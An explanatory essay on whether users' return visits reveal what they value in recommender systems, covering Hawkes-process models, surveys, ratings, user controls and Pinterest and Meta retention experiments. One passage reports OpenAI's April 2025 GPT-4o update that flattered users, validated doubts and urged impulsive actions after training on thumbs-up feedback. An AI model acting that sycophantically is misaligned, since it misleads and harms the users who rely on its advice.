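What return measures depends on the user's alternatives. A user may value world news more than neighbourhood gossip, but read the news elsewhere and open a local app only for the gossip. The slow vector will then point towards gossip. This result is defensible, because Kleinberg and colleagues also subtract the value of the outside option, and a local app may do the most good by offering what others lack. But the slow effect then measures the content's advantage over what is available elsewhere, so a user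 may still value content with a low score.

If users have no alternative, their return visits contain hardly any information about utility. Pupils whose school posts all homework on one site will come back after good and bad sessions alike. The argument from Netflix subscriptions likewise works only if members can cancel easily and have other things to watch.

### Sessions that keep people away

Because infectivity is never negative, the return-visit model cannot distinguish a session that the user deeply regrets from one they forget immediately. If the user visits less after a bad session, the model may also attribute the drop to a low baseline or to other sessions. The model is therefore least accurate for the sessions that people regret, which a platform would most want to identify.

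A modeller can fix this with a nonlinear Hawkes process, in which past events can lower the rate, but not below zero. The existing proofs about recovering the user vectors do not cover this version.

Good sessions can also keep people away for a while, simply because they have had enough. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* models this with two quantities, the rate λ at which a user interacts with the system and the user's interest z, which lies between 0 and 1. If the system responds to a fraction p of interactions by suggesting a break, the two quantities change as follows (the Greek letters have new meanings here):

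dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

The rate of use declines on its own at speed α. Recommendations raise it in proportion to their quality β and the user's remaining interest. Interest recovers at a speed set by γ, and consumption depletes it at a speed set by δ. Ecologists use the same equations to model predators and prey. Here, use corresponds to the predators and interest to the prey.

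Setting both changes to zero gives the long-run rate:

λ* = (γ/δ) × [1/(1 − p)] × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)]

The long-run rate is largest at p = 1 − 2α/β if that number is positive, and at p = 0 otherwise. Breaks therefore raise the rate only for users whose β is more than twice their α, the users whom recommendations draw in most strongly. If β is smaller than α, the user eventually leaves with or without breaks.

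Suppose α = 0.2, β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, with time in days. Without breaks, the user settles at 1.6 interactions a day. The best policy is to suggest a break 60% of the time, which raises the rate to 2.5 a day. But this rate, λ, includes interactions in which the system only suggests a break. Interactions that deliver content fall from 1.6 to 1.0 a day, so the user comes more often but consumes less. A platform would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the policy depending on whether it measured return or consumption.

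The equations also imply that a good session can raise use at first and lower it later. If one especially good session slightly raises the rate of use in the example without breaks, a calculation for small changes gives a rate that stays above normal for about six days. The rate then falls below normal because the user's interest has worn down. It keeps swinging above and below normal, with peaks about 23 days apart, until the effect dies out. The later swings cancel about two-thirds of the early gain. A Hawkes process with positive kernels can represent the gain but not the dip, so it may give a misleading estimate of how long the effect of a good session lasts.

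*Learning to Suggest Breaks* tests its method on about a million real film ratings from the website MovieLens, combined with simulated visits. Personalised breaks raised the long-run rate of use by about 6% compared with never suggesting any. A fixed rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold did almost as well with the best threshold, but that threshold could be chosen only in hindsight, and a slightly lower one reduced long-run use. The simulation takes ratings as utility and lets them drive return, so the experiment is not evidence that return measures utility. The model is still worth taking seriously because people do tire of things they like.

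### Return as a measure for chatbots

Companies also judge chatbots by whether people come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and says that less time in the product is often a sign of success.

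Return visits and success can conflict for a chatbot, as they do for a job site. OpenAI gives the examples of an AI agent that books a doctor's appointment or summarises an inbox without the user being in the app. The better the agent works, the less reason the user may have to open the app. Other users may return every day because they have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of such dependence.

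An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the risk of relying on what users like in the moment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that positive user evaluations in A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to launch it. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

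Those reactions are a form of engagement, so the episode does not show that return would have failed too. Return should be a better guide to utility if flattery disappoints people once they act on it. Someone who follows bad advice about a difficult conversation with their boss will probably find out within days that it was bad, and may trust the chatbot less afterwards. But a user whose chatbot confirms a false belief may never learn that it is false, and may come back every day for more confirmation. The slow effect can track utility only if people learn how useful a session was before they decide whether to return.

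### Which reading of utility the slow effect fits

Of the three readings of utility, the slow effect best matches users' judgment of a session after it ends, because that judgment can influence every later decision to return. For the two to agree, users must learn fairly soon what the session was worth, have similar needs again before the session's influence fades, and be free to go elsewhere. The session must also not have created a habit, an obligation or a stream of notifications that brings them back regardless of their judgment. A recipe site or a search engine comes close to meeting these conditions. A short-video feed offers something people want repeatedly, and they have plenty of alternatives, but its content may well build habits.

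Return visits are weaker evidence of whether people kept to their plans. The viewer who planned to spend fifteen minutes on a video app and stayed for ninety may come back for days because of the concert recording they discovered. The slow effect would then agree with their later verdict but not with their plan. Someone can also plan every visit and still stay too long each time, which the model cannot detect because it averages the items in a session. The slow effect is a reasonable guide to planned use only if sessions have a natural length, such as one language lesson a day, because deciding to visit is then nearly the same as deciding how much to use.

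Second-order desires are the hardest to infer from return, because visits show which desires people acted on, whether or not they wanted to act on them. An unwilling addict and a devoted reader can both come back for years, and someone who wishes they wanted to read may keep returning to clips. The slow effect tracks second-order desires only for people who are glad to have their habits, and visit times do not show who these people are.

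## Checking the estimate against what users say

A platform needs users' own judgements to find out whether the slow component measures utility. It can ask people about what they watched, collect ratings, count complaints, or let users state what they want to see. It could use any of these to test the slow component, and some to replace it. These sources have their own errors, but mostly not the ones that affect return times. For example, a daily streak can bring someone back to a game for months without making them say that the game is worth it.

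### Surveys and quality scores

Many platforms already ask users about single items, for example whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises an 18-person workshop where most of the discussion drew on experience at seven large platforms. Five of the seven used such surveys. These platforms ask a small random sample of users a question and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

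The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed a bell curve, the model would pick the better-rated of two random items about 56 times in 100.

Answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, and YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A platform can also search for the wording that gives the result it wants, and then the answers can't serve as an independent check. Former employees say Facebook, for example, chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

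Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though not all of them did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this at the time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) later reported that a model trained on survey answers raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. Meta asks randomly selected viewers how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). This is some evidence that users' survey answers correlate with whether they return. But the survey may not detect that someone watches too much, since Ben, who watches nine more items than he wants to, could truthfully answer that the eleventh matched his interests perfectly.

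The survey in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, has a similar limit. It asks users whether they intend to return to the platform for similar content. Their answers could show whether the slow component predicts intended returns, but not whether users endorse those returns, because an unwilling addict can also correctly predict that they will be back.

Surveys about the whole platform are too insensitive to test a ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 6,300 answers per group, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. One platform at the workshop recommended surveys about a single session because they fall between surveys about the whole platform and surveys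 about individual items.

Quality scores are another source. A quality score rates an item independently of who sees it, and it can come from paid raters, a trained classifier or a fixed rule. Two results reported at the workshop show why the time horizon matters:

- Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years its overall activity was lower.
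- YouTube gave lower ranks to videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group.

In both cases the effect on use changed direction, as we would expect if impulse acts quickly and value slowly. But the companies defined quality themselves and measured outcomes as amounts of use, so these results support only half of the bridging assumption. Engagement is also not simply the opposite of return, since platforms that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years found that those users were less likely to stay than users who saw the normal ranking.

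A quality score is the same for every user, so it can test the average utility vector but not an individual's. If the slow component measures utility, items that careful raters consider clickbait should score low on it for most users.

### Ratings and choices

People may choose a film eagerly and rate it poorly. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use this difference to estimate what users value without any data on return times. In their model, every item has an enrichment E, which is its inherent value to the user, and a temptation T, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest choice score C, and their ratings reflect a feedback score R:

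C = cE + (1 − c)T

R = rE + (1 − r)T

The weights c and r lie between 0 and 1 and can differ between users. The identifying assumption is that r is larger than c, meaning that users give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues justify this by saying that people reflect more when rating than when choosing.

If the platform knows the weights, it can solve the two equations for enrichment:

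E = [(1 − c)R − (1 − r)C] / (r − c)

With r = 0.75 and c = 0.25, typical values in the paper's simulations, this becomes E = 1.5R − 0.5C. Suppose one film has a feedback score of 6 and a choice score of 8, and another has 5.5 and 4. Their enrichments are 5 and 6.25. The second film is worth more to the user despite its lower feedback score, because temptation inflated the first film's score.

But the order depends on the weights. If ratings reflected only enrichment (r = 1), the first film would be better, 6 to 5.5. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with everything else, assuming that a few numbers per user and per item describe both qualities, but they do not prove that choices and ratings determine the weights.

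This method resembles the return model. Choices and ratings mix enrichment and temptation in different proportions, just as early and late returns mix utility and moreishness. Both methods also need an assumption to determine which quality is which. Here, swapping E with T, c with 1 − c and r with 1 − r leaves every choice and rating unchanged, so the platform can identify enrichment only by assuming that r exceeds c. The return model assumes that moreishness fades faster than utility.

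The assumptions behind the return model and the ratings fail for different reasons. Lasting habits can cause the return model to count temptation as utility. Ratings can be misleading if people rate a film by how much they would like to have enjoyed it, as they may with a wartime documentary they left unwatched for weeks. If both methods agree on what a user values, neither error alone can explain the result. Agreement would therefore be stronger evidence for the estimate than a better fit of either model.

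### What the user would do instead

Knowing an item's enrichment is not enough to decide whether to recommend it, because whether a user chooses it also depends on what else they could do at the time. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

In each round of the model, the user sees a set of recommendations and one outside option drawn at random from a list, and takes whichever item has the highest choice score. The set therefore has the same effect as its highest-scoring item alone, and adding a tempting item can make users worse off if they choose it over something better.

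Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is "locally greedy", which means recommending the item that gives the most expected enrichment in the current round. If the appeal of outside options is unrelated to their enrichment, that quantity is

P × E + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the outside options)

where P is the probability that the user picks the item over the outside option. The proof compares this strategy with one that shows a weaker item first. If the platform would have shown the weaker item later anyway, the order makes no difference. If not, the weaker item has taken the place of a better one. The theorem assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has in each round.

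Suppose c = 0.25 and the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The last two columns give the expected enrichment when the outside options (such as aimless scrolling) are worth 2 on average, and when they (such as studying for an exam) are worth 7.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Chance the user picks it | Alternative worth 2 | Alternative worth 7 |
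|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 16% | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 69% | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Stunt clip | 3 | 9 | 89% | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The science show is the best recommendation for the person who would otherwise scroll, but the documentary is best for the student, mainly because the student will usually decline it and go back to studying. Ranking by enrichment alone would choose the documentary for both people, and so would ranking by a slow vector that measured enrichment perfectly.

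The researchers tested the greedy rule on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm selected 15 items per round for 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated the simulation five times. The greedy rule produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or choice scores. It also outperformed them when the model was estimated from past choices and ratings.

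In one scenario, the average platform item had an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 0, while outside options averaged −5 and 11.7. Surprisingly, ranking by temptation or clicks beat ranking by enrichment or ratings. This happened because, with c = 0.25, the average platform item had a choice score of 2.5 and the average outside option 7.5, so users usually passed over an enriching but dull recommendation for a less enriching outside option. In another scenario, outside options averaged 15 for enrichment and −10 for temptation, giving a choice score of −3.75. Users then tended to pick platform items even though the alternatives were more enriching.

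Anwar and colleagues ran a test with real data from MovieLens, which contains 32 million ratings of 87,500 films by about 201,000 users. They sampled users and films and took 25 ratings from each user. The data do not record which films were recommended to each user, so they simulated the recommendations and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment. After fitting the model, they simulated 50 further rounds of choices, and the greedy rule outperformed ranking films by ratings or by clicks.

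That result is weak evidence, because the simulation assumed the fitted model was true. The theorem already guarantees that the greedy rule has the highest expected enrichment whenever the model holds. Whether real viewers would be better off depends on whether they behave as the model assumes, which the test did not examine.

### A rare button as an anchor

Ratings are common for films but rare for posts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead use an explicit signal as an anchor, the "See less often" button on Twitter's recommended tweets. They assume that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, and use it to estimate how much evidence of value every other behaviour provides.

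The calculation is simple when valued tweets never get a press. Among tweets with a given behaviour, such as a reply,

share not valued = (press rate among all of them) / (press rate among the unvalued ones)

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the unvalued tweets they replied to, and on 0.2% of all tweets they replied to. Then a tenth of the replies went to tweets the user didn't value.

The method requires three assumptions. Value must affect the chance that a user presses the button, whatever else the user has done. Pressing the button must not cause any of the other behaviours. And once a user has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press must give no further information about value.

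The denominator, the press rate on unvalued tweets, is easy to get wrong because people often open a tweet to judge it before pressing the button. Suppose users press the button on 1.6% of the tweets they click. If they pressed it on 2% of unvalued tweets, four-fifths of the clicked tweets would be unvalued, but if that rate were 4% after a click, only two-fifths would be. Milli and colleagues encountered this problem in three days of data on tweets that Twitter had recommended to millions of users through notifications. When they allowed clicks and opens to affect presses, the estimated probability that a user valued a clicked tweet rose from 32% to 65%. With this correction, the estimate was 84% after a click on a link in the tweet, 93% after a reply, and 95% if the user lingered for more than 12 seconds.

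The overall level of these numbers depends partly on an assumption. To estimate how users behave on tweets they don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones selected by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. They warn that if the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, users would have made some of the extra clicks for reasons other than valuing the tweets. The method would then treat part of the algorithm's engagement target as utility.

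The choice of button is a bigger problem for separating utility from impulse. People press "See less often" on content they don't want. Someone who can't stop watching lingers on every clip and has no reason to press it, so the button doesn't identify content that people want too much. An end-of-session button labeled "I stayed longer than I meant to" would be a better anchor, and the same calculation would apply. It could also test the slow component directly, since people should press it less often after sessions with higher slow scores.

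Rare signals can still be useful for ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But a model that used negative feedback, such as hiding a post, raised answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3%.

### Stated preferences and controls

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by experts from universities, civil society and industry, proposes regulation based on users' considered preferences. Platforms would optimise for long-term user value, defined as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". They would have to disclose how they measure this value and offer at least one feed designed to support it, which would be the default for minors. They would also run experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months,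 publish the results and submit them to an independent audit.

The proposal leaves the choice of measure to each platform, within limits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats preferences that users set through controls as the most robust evidence. If few users set any, platforms can use the accounts people follow, surveys, and predictions from either. Any prediction of value must rest on evidence of what users explicitly want, so behaviour that merely correlates with supposed preferences is not enough. By this standard, return times alone would not qualify, but a slow component that predicted survey answers might. *Better Feeds* is less strict and lists long-term retention as a clear signal alongside survey answers. That seems too generous, because people also return out of habit or for lack of alternatives.

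There are also reasons to doubt that controls should rank first. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users touch any ranking control other than following accounts, and those who do may be accepting what the platform set up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes. When users had to switch it on, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left it on when it was the default. The default would not make a fiftyfold difference if the setting recorded a considered preference.

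Controls may be unpopular partly because they are crude. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type what they want, such as posts that are funny but not mean. The system adds a term to the usual engagement score:

score = engagement score + w × (predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request)

Having a language model judge every item against every request would be far too slow for a catalogue of billions. Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models write requests and score films against them, producing 220,000 training examples. They used these to train two smaller models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an item. The dot product of the two lists approximates the language model's judgement. Items can be processed in advance, so a new request needs only one run of the request model, and the system can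 search the whole catalogue instead of reordering a shortlist.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a website for rating films, tried the system for eight minutes and spent another eight with only filters for genre and decade. Written requests raised their average ratings on seven-point scales from 4.4 to 5.4 for control, from 3.2 to 6.2 for ease of expressing preferences, and from 4.9 to 5.7 for satisfaction with the recommendations. Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting when they used written requests and 14% when they used filters alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of films they had already seen fell from 15% with filters alone to 5% with written requests.

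The participants were film enthusiasts, and the study measured their satisfaction with a list of films, not with films they had watched. A request, like adding a film to a DVD queue, is a plan, and people don't always follow their plans or enjoy the results. Written requests are therefore better evidence for utility defined by what users plan to watch than for utility defined by how they judge it afterwards. They could be used to test whether the slow vector points towards what users ask for, but a mismatch would not show whether the vector or the requests were wrong.

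Without such controls, users can steer a feed only through what they accept and refuse. Shirali calculates how far ahead they must look for refusing to be worthwhile. Suppose a tempting item is worth 6 to the user and a better one is worth 8, but other people's behaviour has led the algorithm to offer the tempting one first. A user who refuses it once gives up 6 but reveals their taste, so the algorithm offers the better item from then on. If the user discounts each successive item by a factor g, always accepting is worth 6/(1 − g) and refusing once is worth 8g/(1 − g). Refusing is better only if g exceeds 6/8, which means looking more than 8/(8 − 6) = 4 items ahead. If the tempting item were worth 7.6, the user would have to look more than 20 items ahead.

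A button that signals disinterest lowers this threshold by an amount that depends on how long each item holds the user. Suppose the tempting item holds the user for 12 minutes and each press reduces the user's utility by 0.2. If the better item holds the user for 4 minutes, the threshold falls from 4 items to 3.1. If the better item holds the user for 10 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.6. The button therefore helps less when the tempting item is much more engaging than the better one, which is the case where users most need it.

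A log of what users accept and refuse can mislead anyone who uses it as evidence of what they value. Short-sighted users accept tempting items and never complain, so a lack of refusals doesn't show that they endorse what they were shown. Far-sighted users may refuse items they would have enjoyed, to train the feed.

### Comparing the sources

The table lists the practical differences. In the last column, "gaming" means producing a signal to change the ranking, or choosing a measure because it gives a convenient result.

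| Source | Cost | Coverage | Main bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Interruptions and careful wording | Random sample, but few people answer | Wording, and who answers | Hard for creators, who cannot choose the respondents; easy for the platform, which writes the question |
| Ratings | Some effort for users | Items that people finished and chose to rate | Flattering self-image | Easy, through organised campaigns |
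| Quality scores | Raters or a classifier | Every item, with no difference between users | The raters' standards | Moderate, by imitating what scores well |
| "See less often" | Almost none | Very few presses | Misses content people like too much | Easy, by targeting rivals; platforms can limit each user's influence |
| Settings and requests | Design and some computing | Usually a few per cent of users | Defaults and unrealistic plans | Hard, if they affect only the user's own feed |
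| Refusing tempting items | Whatever the user gives up | Users who look far enough ahead | Confuses strategy with dislike | Easy, since any refusal can be strategic |

Random surveys are best suited to testing the slow component. Their main weakness is that they produce few answers, but this matters less for checking a model than for training one. Even so, platforms make limited use of them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that companies worry that the answers will be noisy and that surveys will annoy people. It also describes how the dating app Hinge fits a survey naturally into its product by asking users how a date went. Their answers can identify a successful match even if the couple never open the app again.

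### A validation study

A platform could run a study to find out whether the slow component or watch time agrees better with users' own judgements of their sessions.

1. Fit the return model to visits before a fixed date and freeze all the estimates. For every later session, record the slow score, the fast score and the total watch time.
2. Draw two sessions per user at random, at least a week apart, whether or not the user comes back afterwards. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, which would exclude everyone who stays away.
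3. Send the question the next day by email or text message, with an answer page outside the app. The message may itself remind people to return, so later fits of the model should leave out the returns that follow surveyed sessions.
4. Ask "Looking back, was this session worth the time you spent on it?" and offer several grades of yes, because most answers will be favourable. Then ask how long the user would have liked to stay. Fix the wording, and the first question as the main outcome, before anyone sees the answers.
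5. For each user whose two answers differ, check whether the session with the higher slow score received the better answer. Do the same for watch time, and compare the two success rates.

Comparing two sessions by the same person prevents a common error. Some people rate everything highly and also use the app a lot, which would make watch time look like a good measure of value across users even if it didn't indicate which of a person's sessions were worthwhile.

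The number of users needed depends on how strongly each measure correlates with the answers. If the correlation is 0.2 for the slow score, as for the survey model reported at the workshop, and 0.1 for watch time, the slow score would be right about 56.4% of the time and watch time about 53.2%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 3,700 pairs of differing answers if the two measures are unrelated. If 60% of pairs differ, about 6,200 users have to answer twice. If one in ten invited users does so, the platform has to invite about 62,000.

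If the fast score predicts users' answers as well as the slow score does, the model has found two effects on return visits, but the difference between them has nothing to do with endorsement. The analyst should also compare kinds of content. For example, games with daily streaks might have high slow scores even though users say they don't value them much. The slow component would then be picking up habit for those games, even if it works for other content.

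The test can fail even if the bridging assumption is true, because errors in the estimated utility vector also weaken the correlation. In the earlier simulation settings, the estimated error for a single user was about 316% after 1,000 sessions. If session content is spread evenly over all directions, an error of that size reduces a true correlation of 0.2 to about 0.06. Watch time would then outperform the utility estimate, even though utility really does have the slower effect. With 12,000 sessions and an error of 91%, the correlation would be about 0.15. The platform should therefore pool similar users and run the planted-signal test before surveying users.

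Non-response is harder to fix. People who regret an evening on the app may ignore a message about it. The platform can offer a larger payment to a random subset of those who did not answer and see whether their judgements differ from those of the people who did. An outside organisation could also run the survey, which would reduce the temptation to choose a question that gives a convenient answer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends external surveys of regret for a similar purpose.

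The same survey answers can show whether the return model is needed. The analyst would train a simple model on half of the users' answers, using only item embeddings and ordinary engagement, and test it on the other half. If the simple model predicts endorsement better than the slow score does, the platform could rank by predicted answers instead. If combining the two predicts endorsement best, return times contain information that the simple model lacks.

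Even a clear success could have another explanation, since a person may both pick different content and judge the session more kindly on a relaxed evening. To rule this out, the platform can choose two themes for each user, one that the slow component favours and one that predicted watch time favours, fill a session with one of them at random, and ask the same question the next day. About 1,600 answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. As with return visits, the analyst should compare the groups by the theme offered, including people who left at once.

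## Choosing what to rank for

Even if a platform has estimated a user's utility vector accurately, and survey answers confirm that it reflects what the user values, the platform still has to decide what to maximise. Ranking by the slow vector maximises utility per session. Agarwal and colleagues also discuss maximising a user's total utility over a long period, or the number of visits. These objectives can favour different items for the same user.

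### One user, three objectives

In this example, a user has a baseline rate of 0.3 visits per unit of time and perpendicular moreishness and utility vectors of length 1. The platform always shows the user the same kind of item. A utility item points along the utility vector, and an impulse item points along the moreishness vector. A mixed item has a dot product of 0.6 with the moreishness vector and 0.8 with the utility vector.

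The link function (x + 1)/4 converts these products into infectivities. The long-run visit rate is 0.3 / (1 − the sum of the two infectivities). As in the simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, the slow infectivity serves as the utility of a session. Multiplying it by the visit rate gives utility per unit of time.

| Item always shown | Fast infectivity | Slow infectivity (utility per session) | Visits per unit of time | Utility per unit of time |
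|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Impulse | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A platform that maximises utility per session chooses the utility item. One that counts visits prefers the mixed item and ranks the other two equally, although the utility item gives the user twice as much utility as the impulse item.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise the number of visits just by making sessions moreish enough to keep bringing the user back. In their model, maximising visits is in fact the same as maximising engagement, because the visit rate depends on an item only through its dot product with the sum of the two user vectors. This is the score they used to represent engagement ranking in their simulations. A platform that maximises visits would therefore gain nothing from separating the vectors.

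Utility per unit of time also favours the mixed item. No embedding of length 1 gives more than 0.9 in this example, so the objective selects a fairly moreish item by design. Agarwal and colleagues anticipate this, saying that an item with good utility and good moreishness might be better than one with the best utility but little moreishness, because it brings the user back more often.

They also suggest that a platform might alternate between high-utility and moreish sessions. In the basic model this doesn't help, because the number of visits over a long period equals the number of spontaneous visits plus the sum of the sessions' infectivities, whatever order the sessions come in. Alternating between the utility item and the impulse item gives 1.2 visits and a utility of 0.45 per unit of time, halfway between the results for each item alone. Alternation could help only if the order of sessions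 mattered, for example because people tire of one kind of content.

### The cost of the user's time

Summing utility over time counts every extra visit as a gain, even though the user could have spent that time on something else. Compared with the utility item, the mixed item adds 0.8 visits and 0.3 units of utility per unit of time, so each extra visit adds 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 units of utility. If the user could have gained more than that by spending the session's time elsewhere, the utility item is the better choice. If that time is worth 0.4 per session, the net utility per unit of time is 0.12 for the utility item, 0.10 for the mixed item and −0.18 for the impulse item.

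The threshold looks high because the link function assigns 0.25 to a session whose utility product is zero. Relative to that baseline, the utility item is worth 0.25 per session and the threshold is 0.125. The order therefore reverses once a session's harm to the user exceeds half the benefit of the best session.

The platform cannot infer this cost from visit times, but surveys can help. In the model, a session is worth having if its slow infectivity exceeds its cost. The platform can therefore ask users whether sessions were worth their time and find the slow score at which the typical answer changes from no to yes. The cost will vary with what the user would otherwise be doing.

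Ranking for utility per session is the safer default because it gives the platform no credit for bringing people back more often. Its weakness is that users may leave a worthwhile but dull feed for something worse. A platform that wants credit for extra visits should first show that users consider those visits worth the time.

### How Pinterest optimises for return

Platforms that optimise for return visits use simpler methods than a two-kernel model. Pinterest, where users save images and links called Pins, has published two detailed accounts of its methods.

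*Save, Revisit, Retain*, from November 2025, starts from the observation that people often return to Pins they have saved. The researchers labelled a saved Pin a success if the user saw it again in their own profile on the same day, or clicked on it there within a week. They trained the ranking model on about 6.6 billion examples to predict this outcome, and added the prediction to the usual weighted score with a weight 27% higher than that of a save. The test ran from late April to late June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18% per user.

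Users saved many Pins about health, parenting and crafts but revisited them relatively rarely, whereas they often revisited Pins about beauty and architecture. Ranking with the new label increased saves most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to reduce them for finance, health and quotes. This shift could be a loss for users, since someone who has learned an exercise routine from a Pin may not need to look at it again.

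The timing of revisits also differed by topic. For health, 18% of first-week clicks came on days three to six after the save, compared with 11% for finance. A two-kernel model would use this kind of difference, although returning to a saved Pin is not the same as returning to the platform. Pinterest's label combines early and late revisits, so the ranking penalised both topics for their low totals.

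The other account, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026), aims to find behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in activity. It starts with users who had been active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such cases was shown random pairs of users in which only one had become more active, and it could identify that user about two times in three.

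Saving Pins, exploring from one Pin to related ones, and engaging deeply with varied topics all predicted the change. Clicks and brief contact with many topics seemed to predict it too, but the relationship became negative when the researchers accounted for how many Pins a user had seen. Deliberate actions were better predictors than sheer volume, as the bridging assumption would suggest. However, the researchers didn't ask these users what they valued.

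The researchers also found that people return sooner after longer sessions. The median time to the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, and about 2.7 hours shorter with a cutoff of twenty minutes. They note that this result is observational. People who use Pinterest heavily probably have both longer sessions and shorter gaps, regardless of the effect of any one session. In the return-visit model, moreish sessions produce quick returns, so a platform that treats faster return as a sign of value may be rewarding impulse.

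Pinterest used these findings to change its home feed ranking in three ways. The first change rewarded Pins that lead to further saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session. The second penalised Pins that people open and leave almost at once, and the third gave more weight to Pins outside a user's established interests. Pinterest tested each change on 1.5% of the feed's traffic for about a month. In the table, a "successful" session has at least one action such as a save, search or click.

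| Change to the ranking | Effect on return | Effect on total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict revisits to saved Pins | Active users +0.10% | +0.39% |
| Reward deeper sessions | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly active users +0.1% | +0.10% |
| Penalise quick exits | Successful sessions +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Reward new interests | Successful sessions +0.10% | +0.15% |

The penalty for quick exits at first applied to any Pin that a user left within one second without a later action such as a save. Overall results for the home feed improved early on, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. With a half-second limit for those users, the trends were positive for both less active and more active users.

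Pinterest can also increase return visits by sending people reminders. *UniPinRec* (2026) describes a new model that, among other uses, selects the Pins in Pinterest's emails and push notifications. The number of users who opened a push notification rose by 0.91%, and by 1.72% among lapsed users. Weekly active users rose by 0.09%, almost as much as active users did in the revisit experiment. If the goal is return visits, a well-chosen reminder helps the platform about as much as better recommendations do.

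### Retention as an end in itself

Pinterest and most other companies treat return visits as the goal rather than as evidence of utility. *Save, Revisit, Retain* calls retention an important business objective that drives growth and revenue. A company with this goal has no reason to separate utility from impulse, because a visit counts the same whatever caused it, and discarding the fast effect would remove a useful predictor of return.

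This goal affects the choice of evidence, as a survey experiment at Meta shows. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions about single videos, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Asking whether users intended to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time did not improve it. Meta therefore added intention to return to its ranking, and in a 14-day test sessions per user rose by 0.03% and negative feedback fell by about 1.5%.

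"Worth your time" is much closer to utility, but it was useless for Meta's purpose. Its failure to predict return is only weak evidence against the bridging assumption, since one video can have little influence on a later visit and the next day may be too soon for a lasting effect to be noticeable. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish longer-term effects on users' value.

Companies that pursue retention also consider quality. In a December 2025 engineering post, Pinterest says that showing only engaging content tends to promote clickbait with limited long-term engagement, and that it uses surveys to teach its systems what users consider good. But Pinterest values quality partly as a means to retention. A guide it produced with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, quoted by Social Media Today, recommends quality and survey signals because they can increase retention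 more than predicted engagement alone. This reason applies only as long as quality and retention rise together.

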